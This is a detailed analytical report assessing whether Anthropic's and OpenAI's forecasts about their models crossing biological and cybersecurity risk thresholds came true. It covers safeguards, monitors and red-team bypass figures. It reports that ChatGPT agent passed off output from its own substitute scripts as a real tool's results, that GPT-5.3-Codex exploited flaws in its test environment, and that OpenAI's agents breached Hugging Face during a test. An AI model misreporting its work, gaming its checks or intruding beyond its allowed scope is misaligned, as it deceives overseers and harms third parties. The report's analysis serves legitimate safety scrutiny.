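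Anthropic's best evidence came from a public contest to defeat an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got past them on all eight, and each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic cautioned that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the contest and might be easier to defeat.

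### Did the forecast come true?

Under the scoring rules, the forecast counts as outcome (b), precautionary activation. Opus 4 qualifies as the next model because it was the more capable of the two.

Other readings of the forecast give different results, because "next model" and "may require" are ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's direct successor was Sonnet 4, so a reader could reasonably have taken "our next model" to mean Sonnet 4. "Require" could mean that the model has the dangerous ability, or that Anthropic must apply the safeguards under its policy. "May require" could mean only that Anthropic would be unable to rule out the need for them.

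| Reading of "may require ASL-3 safeguards" | If the next model is Opus 4 | If the next model is Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot rule out the need | True | False |
| Anthropic's policy demands the safeguards | True | False |
| The model has crossed CBRN-3 | Not settled | False |

The middle row applies to Opus 4 even though Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic's policy treats a model as over the threshold if the company cannot rule that out.

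The reading in the top row fits the original sentence best. Anthropic wrote that its next model "may require" safeguards, not that it would cross a threshold, and three months later it could not say whether Opus 4 required them. But that reading also makes the forecast easier to fulfil, because inconclusive tests would be enough, and several of Anthropic's tests were already inconclusive in February.

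Whether the forecast came true depends more on which model it referred to than on how its verb is read, since it fails for Sonnet 4 on every reading. A warning about dangerous abilities most naturally refers to the most capable model a company is about to release, which favors Opus 4. Anthropic's later phrase "next, most advanced model" supports this, but Anthropic wrote it after it knew which models it was releasing. If the forecast referred to the next Sonnet model, it was one generation early, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September 2025, seven months after the forecast.

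### Whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it was still evaluating whether the model needed those safeguards and might return it to ASL-2. It does not appear to have ever announced a conclusion. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) that it had still not determined whether Opus 4, its update Opus 4.1, or the new Sonnet 4.5 had definitively passed the threshold.

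The safeguards spread to nearly all of its later models. By 2026 Anthropic was assessing models against CB-1, the successor to CBRN-3.

| Released | Model | Safeguards | Anthropic's position on CBRN-3 or CB-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Not determined |
| May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | Ruled out |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Not determined |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Not determined |
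| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Ruled out |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | No finding stated |
| April to June 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | Safeguards for CB-1 | Varies (see below) |
| July to October 2026 | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | ASL-3 protections or equivalent | Treated as having reached CB-1 |

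In June 2026 Anthropic came close to saying that its models had crossed the threshold. It wrote of Sonnet 5 that "we think it is capable" of significantly helping people with basic technical training to produce known weapons, which is nearly the definition of CB-1. It also wrote that Mythos 5 had abilities in areas like biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". Taken alone, these statements would strongly support outcome (a) for both models.

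But Anthropic was more cautious in July, when it released Opus 5. In its summary for that model, it said it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold, and it said much the same about Fable 5.1 in September. On that view, the June statements describe how Anthropic treats its models, and Anthropic has not shown that any of them, including Opus 4, has the ability. The score for the February forecast stays the same, because the release of Opus 4 had already resolved it.

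Anthropic has little practical reason to determine whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, because it has since retired the model and replaced the threshold. A firm answer would probably require an expensive trial with real laboratory work, and the main benefit would have been to let Anthropic remove the model's safeguards.

Anthropic also hasn't needed a firm answer for newer models, because it can compare them with older ones. It kept Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 after finding that the model performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6, which already had those safeguards. It treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" that way. By October 2026 Anthropic was applying the same approach even to Haiku 5.5, a small model whose weapons tests were all automated.

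## OpenAI and the High level in biology, February to July 2025

OpenAI published its forecast about biological weapons in the *Deep Research System Card* on 25 February 2025, one day after Anthropic published its own. The card covers deep research, an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected rapid progress to continue and its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

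OpenAI repeated this forecast in April and, in different words, in June. On 17 July it treated a model as High in biology for the first time. In the meantime, it had rewritten the framework that defines High.

### The evidence in February

OpenAI rated its deep research agent Medium for chemical and biological weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Under the framework of December 2023, a model could reach High by giving enough help to someone with only basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI was therefore forecasting that its models would soon be useful to much less qualified people.

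OpenAI tested the agent on biology with six sets of questions, including some on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down. It did not list any trial measuring how much better people do with the model's help. Anthropic had reported such a trial the day before.

Deep research may have scored too high by finding some of the answers online, although OpenAI had kept some of the questions off the internet entirely. But better prompting or fine-tuning might have raised the scores, so OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

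OpenAI extrapolated from "current trends" to predict that its models, which it described as "on the cusp" of the High level, would reach it "in the near future". It did not say how fast scores had been rising or what score would count as High. It said it was putting more money into safeguards and harder tests, and it urged others to prepare, for instance by guarding the materials an attacker would need.

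### The new framework and the old forecast

Seven weeks later, on 15 April, OpenAI replaced its framework. It dropped the Low and Medium ratings, writing that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That understates the role of Medium, because the old framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated Medium or lower.

OpenAI also reworded High. The table compares the two versions for biology.

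| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training | High if it enables them to create a CBRN threat | High if it enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Baseline for measuring the help | Not fixed | Tools available in 2021 |
| Help for experts with novel threats | High for any novel threat, Critical for a highly dangerous one | Critical for a highly dangerous one; otherwise not covered |
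| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Moved to a list of areas for further research |
| Release of a High model | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Allowed once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The February forecast was about models' ability to help novices create known biological threats. That ability qualifies as High in both versions, so the threshold stayed the same under the scoring rules. OpenAI evidently thought so too, because the day after the change it reprinted the forecast in a new system card, including the phrase "our high risk threshold".

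The rewording still affected how easily a model could qualify. OpenAI removed one way of reaching High, through experts and novel threats, but the forecast had not relied on it. The fixed baseline of 2021 tools probably matters more. In 2023 OpenAI had compared its lowest risk level with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines. If existing resources come to include other chatbots, every new chatbot raises the baseline, and a model has to be much better than its rivals to count as a meaningful help. With a 2021 baseline, everything that AI has added since then counts, so even a small improvement on last year's model could be enough to reach High.

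The change in the release rule got more attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. This slightly overstates the change, since the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a model that was High without safeguards, but only if the safeguarded version scored Medium or below on the same tests.

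The new rule is more flexible, letting OpenAI count monitoring, account bans and restricted access among its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". A company that can call a model High and still sell it has less reason to avoid the label. OpenAI was therefore more likely after April to declare that its forecast had come true, although the forecast's meaning had not changed.

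### The models that stayed below High

On 16 April OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, its first under the new framework. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any category. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) cites the earlier card and repeats its February forecast almost word for word, still using the phrase "in the near future" 50 days later.

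It was not very surprising that o3 fell short of High, because deep research already ran on an early version of it. OpenAI also released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 Pro between the February forecast and July, and designated none of them as High. If OpenAI had written "our next model" in February, as Anthropic did, its forecast would have been wrong within days, when GPT-4.5 came out.

OpenAI was already building safeguards for biology. With o3 and o4-mini, it introduced a monitor, a separate reasoning model that can block dangerous answers. Outside testers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get biological weapons advice and had flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four of them. OpenAI cautioned that the simulation did not account for attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them.

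In its last statement before the resolution, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, while current models such as o3 remained below it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, saying he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the level. OpenAI gave Axios no exact date.

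Heidecke's version at least identifies which models to check, but "some of" means that any one successor could fall short without disproving it. Heidecke also told Axios that nobody was yet seeing completely new biological threats, and that the worry was novices repeating what experts already know how to do, which is the same ability OpenAI had described in February.

The June statement is less impressive as a forecast than its certainty suggests. OpenAI said in the same post that it runs its biology tests during training to measure a model's abilities early and regularly. The model that settled the forecast came out 29 days later, so OpenAI may well have already had some of that model's test results when it made the statement, though it did not say whether it did.

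### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search many sources as deep research does, operate a web browser, and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

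OpenAI's earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI believed that recent steps like this one, though each might look minor by itself, could together take a model across the threshold.

OpenAI tested the agent on much the same questions as o3. The results for both include versions that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide which questions the models could answer.

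| Test | Expert or human score | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on five stages of making a weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | 40% (human average) | Above 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | 43% with browsing, later revised to below 42% | Best of OpenAI's models, but below 42% |
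| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

o3 had already passed every human score in this table that ChatGPT agent passed. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, had beaten the human average in virology. Only one result in April had put o3 above the median expert, by one percentage point. That score fell below the experts' 42% after OpenAI removed more questions that the model might have looked up.

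The evidence for a real change came mostly from outside OpenAI. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried a version of the agent that would not refuse requests. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit greatly from finding and comparing several sources, and about as good on tasks that benefit little from this. They thought this ability gave the agent some qualitatively new skills that would be especially useful to an attacker.

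SecureBio got its clearest result from World-Class Biology, a very hard test it had written with experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions from the test that depend on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

With only ten questions, an agent no better than o3 would still get four or more right about 5% of the time, assuming one attempt per question and a 15% chance of success on each. SecureBio also chose the questions to suit the agent's particular strength. That is a sensible way to test whether searching helps, but the result is weak evidence of how much better the agent is at biology in general.

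The published figures compare the agent with o3, not with deep research, which could also search and combine many sources and which OpenAI had rated Medium in February. Some of what SecureBio found in July may therefore have been available for five months.

SecureBio's other results were mixed:

- On 15 hard virology questions the agent failed, as o3 did.
- On two private tests, about human pathogens and molecular biology, it scored below o3 on the selected questions. The agent seemed to have changed during the testing and was answering after one short step of reasoning, so this may understate its ability.
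- It got a perfect score in nearly every run on a task that involved designing DNA fragments.
- It partly succeeded at a task about acquiring a pathogen by evading a control on access, and got past an error that had stopped earlier models.
- It could not install a tool for designing proteins. It wrote its own substitute scripts and then passed off their output as the real tool's.

Two virologists from SecureBio also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They noted that it gave more accurate references than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach, and that it could handle multi-part requests in a single conversation.

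OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge questions about as well as a specialist, but did worse when it had to act, for example by operating design software, partly because of technical glitches.

The seven experts saw substantial potential for the agent to help people do things they otherwise couldn't. But they thought it would mainly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

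High is defined by what novices can do, but the experts saw the clearest benefit for people with more skill. OpenAI planned for this gap. It guarded against the novice route and also against a model helping experts to make or modify known threats. Its advisers considered such help to experts dangerous, even though the High threshold does not cover it.

### Whether the model or the standard of proof had changed

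OpenAI's standard of proof for the High level changed between April and July 2025. In April it had not shown that o3 could help a novice make a biological weapon, so it classified o3 as below High and released it without High safeguards. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, although it had not shown that the agent could give a novice such help either.

OpenAI's framework did not require the change. The options it lists for the Safety Advisory Group do not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High, though the list is not meant to be complete. Under the framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but OpenAI does not have to apply the High label. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, required the precaution.

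The argument that the model had changed rests on what it could do with tools. Someone planning an attack has to find scattered information, check it, and deal with repeated obstacles. An agent that can search, run code and use websites may help with that even if its scores on multiple-choice tests barely improve. The accumulation argument is also a good one. If OpenAI compares each model only with the previous one, its models can go from harmless to dangerous in small steps without OpenAI noticing that they have crossed the threshold. The threshold is defined relative to 2021, so all the improvements since then count together.

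But the accumulation argument does not apply only to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp in February and again in April, so it could have used the same reasoning to treat o3 as High. It did not do so retroactively, and in a table in the July card it still labelled o4-mini as "not a High capability model in biology". OpenAI has not published the scores that would indicate a crossing on each test, so outsiders cannot check whether the agent reached one that o3 had missed.

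Two other things had changed by July, and both made caution cheaper. One was the release rule. Under the framework of 2023, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards brought the agent down to Medium. The other was that most of the safeguards already existed. OpenAI had been working on them for more than a year and had tried out early versions on o3. (Anthropic had also made a precautionary decision of the same kind eight weeks earlier, for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI does not mention it as a reason.)

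The safeguards for ChatGPT agent covered all of its traffic. A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation was about biology, and caught 96% of those that were. A slower reasoning model then judged whether an answer was safe to show. On a set of hard examples, including some that an earlier version had missed, it caught 84% of the dangerous ones. Heidecke had told Axios in June that even 99% would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". The 84% is not directly comparable with his 99%, because ordinary conversations are much easier to judge than this test set, but it shows that the second stage was not near perfection on hard cases. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and relied on account bans and human reviewers.

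### Did the forecast come true?

Under the scoring rules, this is outcome (b), precautionary activation. OpenAI's statements count as one event. The lead time was 142 days from the February statement and 29 days from the June statement.

| Date | Statement | Days before 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Models will cross High "in the near future" | 142 |
| 16 April | The same, repeated | 92 |
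| 18 June | "Upcoming AI models" will reach High; "some of the successors" of o3, according to Heidecke | 29 |

Anthropic's forecast had the same outcome, but that outcome fits OpenAI's wording less well than Anthropic's. Anthropic had written only that its next model "may require" stronger safeguards, while OpenAI had written that its models would cross the threshold. In July, OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that one had.

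OpenAI did well on timing, since its forecast came true in less than five months, which is the near future by any ordinary reading. But the date depends on the standard of proof. If OpenAI had applied July's standard in April, o3 would probably have confirmed the forecast after 50 days. With April's standard still in place in July, ChatGPT agent would probably have stayed below High, and the forecast would have remained open.

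Heidecke's wording leaves open whether ChatGPT agent counts as a successor of o3. OpenAI described the agent as a model in the same family as o3. GPT-5, released on 7 August, was the undisputed successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, as the model that follows o3. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High too, so on the strictest reading the outcome was the same but came 50 days after the June forecast instead of 29.

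### From GPT-5 to GPT-Rosalind-5.5

For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI reused its wording from three weeks earlier. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called its approach precautionary.

By June 2026, OpenAI no longer called its High designation in biology precautionary or added that definitive evidence was missing. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of the general model GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for biology and drug discovery. It reports that the biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical.

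This might be the determination that OpenAI had held back in 2025. If so, a model had crossed High by 3 June 2026 at the latest, 463 days after the first forecast, which is a rather long time for a forecast about the near future. But the sentence is about the evaluations, which can only indicate a possible crossing. Later in the same card, OpenAI goes back to "treating this launch as High", as it had done for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not claim to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, and it reports no laboratory trial of that kind.

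The tests had become harder, as OpenAI had promised in February 2025. One new set has 156 troubleshooting questions about protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and altered so that they matched no published version. Two others test design skills, and OpenAI published its cutoffs for both. It would be concerned if a model could, at least 50% of the time, pick out the one protein in five that binds to its target, or if a model's DNA designs beat those of a freely available program 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of the DNA cutoff.

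OpenAI had also come to allow a different kind of safeguard under the High label. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 refuses, and did not block the model's answers in real time. It relied mainly on limiting access to vetted organisations, along with later monitoring and the model's refusal of plainly malicious requests.

OpenAI has disclosed less about the Critical level in biology. In April 2025 it made that level harder to reach by removing one of the old criteria, which classed a model as Critical if it enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known threat. A model still counts as Critical if it helps experts design highly dangerous new threats. Specialists from the company Signature Science tested ChatGPT agent on this and rated none of their sessions as Critical. OpenAI also places GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below Critical in that model's card,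 but the card contains no estimate of how far below and no forecast that a later model will reach Critical.

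## OpenAI and the cybersecurity levels: High in February 2026, Critical in September 2026

OpenAI's second set of forecasts was about hacking. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published on 18 November 2025, described a new model for long programming tasks. The model was better at hacking than any OpenAI had released before, but OpenAI placed it below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected rapid progress to continue and "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". It had written almost the same sentence about biology that February.

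OpenAI's forecast came true on 5 February 2026, when it labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High. On 1 September it announced that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had warned about High for months before applying the label, but it first said that a model might be Critical when it was already testing that model.

### The forecasts of High

OpenAI made four main statements about the High level in the eleven weeks before it treated a model as High.

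| Date | Statement | Days before 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Models will cross High "in the near future" | 79 |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI is planning as though each new model could reach High | 57 |
| 18 December 2025 | The November forecast, repeated word for word | 49 |
| 23 January 2026 | OpenAI will reach High "soon" (Sam Altman, its chief executive) | 13 |

The November forecast, like the one about biology, names no model and gives no probability or deadline. OpenAI did start to act on the forecast. A day later, in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), it said it was strengthening its safeguards to prepare for High.

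In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cybersecurity capability. A planning assumption like this is weaker than a prediction, since a company might sensibly prepare for something it considers only 10% likely. But OpenAI also said it expected coming models to keep improving at the recent pace. As evidence, it gave its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

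The post also describes High more loosely than the framework does. Under the post's description, a model could qualify by giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas the framework requires it to automate either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. OpenAI's system cards used the framework's wording, so the difference does not affect the score.

OpenAI released two more models that December without treating either as High. According to the *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, one day after the post about planning for High. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, followed on the 18th. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, repeats OpenAI's November forecast. Neither release counts as a miss, because OpenAI had said only that "models" would cross the threshold.

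Altman came closest to naming the model. In a post on X on 23 January, reproduced in VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026), he announced several launches over the coming month for Codex, OpenAI's programming product, and wrote, "We are going to reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon." The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* took this to mean that the Codex updates themselves would reach High. The next Codex model did, but it was released only 13 days after the post, so OpenAI had presumably already tested it by the time Altman posted.

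### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It used the capture-the-flag puzzles to measure the ability to find advanced flaws. The Cyber Range, a group of simulated networks that OpenAI built, measured whole attacks, and CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications, measured consistency.

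A model had to do very well on all three tests to reach High, but OpenAI did not consider that sufficient. The puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are tidier than real ones and have no defenders to interrupt an attack.

The table also includes results from Irregular, a security company that tested the models for OpenAI. OpenAI changed its scenarios over time, so the Cyber Range row uses the 15 scenarios reported in February.

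| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | GPT-5.2-Codex, December | GPT-5.3-Codex, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 76%, below the threshold | Higher than in November | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex; passed |
| CVE-Bench | Below the threshold | 87%, below the threshold | 90%; passed |
| Cyber Range | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15; passed |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 37% | 79%, later 68% | 86% |
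| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 41% | 80%, later 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 43% | 49%, later 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: long multi-stage scenarios | Not reported | None solved | None solved |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

In November the Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High. It also advised OpenAI to make the tests harder, speed up work on safeguards, and consider whether a model could cause severe harm in ways the framework did not describe. In December the group and OpenAI's leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for a High classification.

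GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it therefore could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it had, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The consistency test gives little reason to treat the two models differently. GPT-5.2-Codex failed CVE-Bench with 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed with 90%. OpenAI has not published the threshold, but it lies between those scores if neither the threshold nor the older model's score changed after December. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts per model, so the gap of three percentage points is about three attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4.5 points. Chance could easily have put one model above the threshold and the other below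 it.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved more on the Cyber Range, solving 12 scenarios to its predecessor's 8, including one that had previously required hints. It also found unintended solutions to two scenarios by exploiting flaws in the test environment, which OpenAI then repaired.

However, four of the 15 scenarios were new, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of them while the older models solved none. Of the 11 scenarios OpenAI had used in December, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9, and OpenAI had apparently had little difficulty judging that model below High. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so, as in Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test, it can pass even when it usually fails.

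OpenAI's cybersecurity decision was still more orderly than its biology decision about ChatGPT agent, with less sign that it changed its standard of proof from one model to the next. By November it had named three tests a model would have to pass before it could count as High, and it applied the label to the first model that passed all three. However, outsiders cannot check the thresholds, and OpenAI had not said that passing would be enough to trigger the safeguards.

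### What outside measurements show about the timing

Irregular's results suggest that the biggest improvement came in December. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded roughly twice as often as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two of the three kinds of challenge, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges for the newer model. OpenAI classified GPT-5.2-Codex as below High. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking networks, about the same at evading detection, and slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

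The general version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, scoring 100%, 80% and 53%. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Thinking eight weeks earlier without the High label.

These comparisons are rough because Irregular also changed how it ran the models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied heavily on compaction, which condenses earlier work so that a model can continue once its working memory is full. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction in November and used it fully from December, which probably explains part of the jump. GPT-5.2-Codex's scores also moved by up to 11 points when Irregular retested it, so a three-point difference between two models is very weak evidence that one is more capable.

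Compaction also weakens the evidence for the trend that OpenAI described in December. Scores on OpenAI's own puzzles had nearly tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI attributed much of the gain to compaction. Irregular tested the newer model without full use of compaction and found it about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 11 and 1 for GPT-5. Irregular's report alone would have given no reason in November to expect the High level within three months, but OpenAI correctly expected it.

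The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that faster trend.

| Period | Days | Growth if length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
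|---|---|---|---|
| November forecast to High | 79 | 1.25x | 1.5x |
| High to Critical | 208 | 1.8x | 2.7x |

On either estimate, OpenAI's models would have improved by only a quarter to a half between the first forecast and GPT-5.3-Codex. So they must have been close to the threshold in November, as OpenAI implied and the CVE-Bench scores suggest.

The second row is harder to reconcile with the framework, because the step from attacking reasonably hardened targets to breaking into many hardened critical systems sounds much bigger than a 1.8-fold or 2.7-fold increase in task length. Progress may have been faster than the trend, as the institute's later results suggest, or the two levels may be closer together than their descriptions imply. The institute didn't design its measure around OpenAI's thresholds, so the measure can't show which explanation is right.

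### How the forecast of High scores

This is outcome (b), precautionary activation. The lead time was 79 days from the first of the four statements and 13 days from the last. The 79 days are a little over half the 142-day lead time for biology.

Altman described the result more strongly than his company did. On the day of the release, he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI said in its announcement that there was no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyber attacks. His wording matters more than most executives' would, because the framework gives the chief executive the final decision. But OpenAI states in the system card, its formal account of that decision, that it was not certain, so Altman's short post on X is not enough to change the outcome to (a).

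OpenAI later stopped stressing its uncertainty. It had applied High safeguards to a general-purpose model by 5 March, the date of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In August it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), though, it still said it was "treating" the new versions of that model as High.

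Astra provides a definite finding that OpenAI's models crossed High, because any model with Critical abilities also meets the definition of High. They had therefore crossed it by 1 September 2026 at the latest. That is 287 days after the first forecast, which is a long time to call "the near future".

The forecasts seem to have helped OpenAI prepare. On 10 December it promised a programme that would give people who defend computer systems more access to its models' hacking abilities, and it launched this alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and sent some risky traffic to a weaker model. It said these safeguards took months of intensive work, so that work must have begun well before Altman's post.

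### Astra and the first statement about Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests run "over the past few days" and expert assessments. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had learned that its own agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the breach.

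OpenAI does not seem to have forecast a Critical model before its August post. Its forecasts in November, December and January were only about High. In the August post, it presented the warning as part of a pattern and cited its June 2025 statement about biology as the precedent. If it had already predicted a Critical model in cybersecurity, it would probably have cited that instead.

The August statement is at best a weak forecast. "Cannot rule out" does not mean "likely", and the statement would have remained true even if further tests had shown that Astra was below Critical. It also describes a model that already existed. The previous Sunday, OpenAI had published proofs for ten long-standing mathematical problems that Astra had solved, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

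Someone forecasting a future model has to predict how well its training will go, when it will be ready, and how the company will judge the results. Once the model exists and early tests are in, only the company's judgment is still uncertain, so a company that makes its forecast then can look accurate without any foresight.

Suppose each new model has a 20% chance of reaching a threshold, and early tests flag 90% of the models that reach it and 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, the tests would flag 18 that reach the threshold and 8 that don't. If the company issued a warning only when the tests flagged a model, 69% of its warnings would come true (18 ÷ 26), even though it couldn't tell before the tests which models would cross.

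The November forecast was riskier because OpenAI made it without knowing the final results for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2-Codex, both of which turned out to be below High by OpenAI's own standards. Altman's January statement is more like the one about Astra, because he probably already knew how the model had done.

A late warning is also less useful at the Critical level. Two weeks' notice before a release may still help with High safeguards, but Critical safeguards are due during development. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it was already using a trained version of the model.

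### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after the first statement and 208 days after it first treated a model as High. This is outcome (a), a threshold determined to be crossed. OpenAI did not use "precautionary" or "cannot rule out" this time, and it repeated the finding when it released the model two days later.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The results OpenAI published on 1 September mostly concern the first, finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help.

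Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set while producing much less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

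In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in real software, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and built working attacks on both. This is far stronger evidence than OpenAI had for High in February, when it relied on puzzles, known web flaws and simulated networks.

The published results may not cover the whole definition of Critical, though. It requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened systems, but the examples are one browser, one operating system, and a set of flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The first condition also rules out human intervention, and OpenAI does not say how much guidance the experts gave. However, OpenAI based its finding on more tests than these, and software this widely used is probably among the hardest to break into, so a model that can do it could plausibly attack many easier targets.

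### What Critical required during development

For a Critical model, OpenAI has to guard against people using the model to attack others and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. The model can take such actions inside the company before any customer has access.

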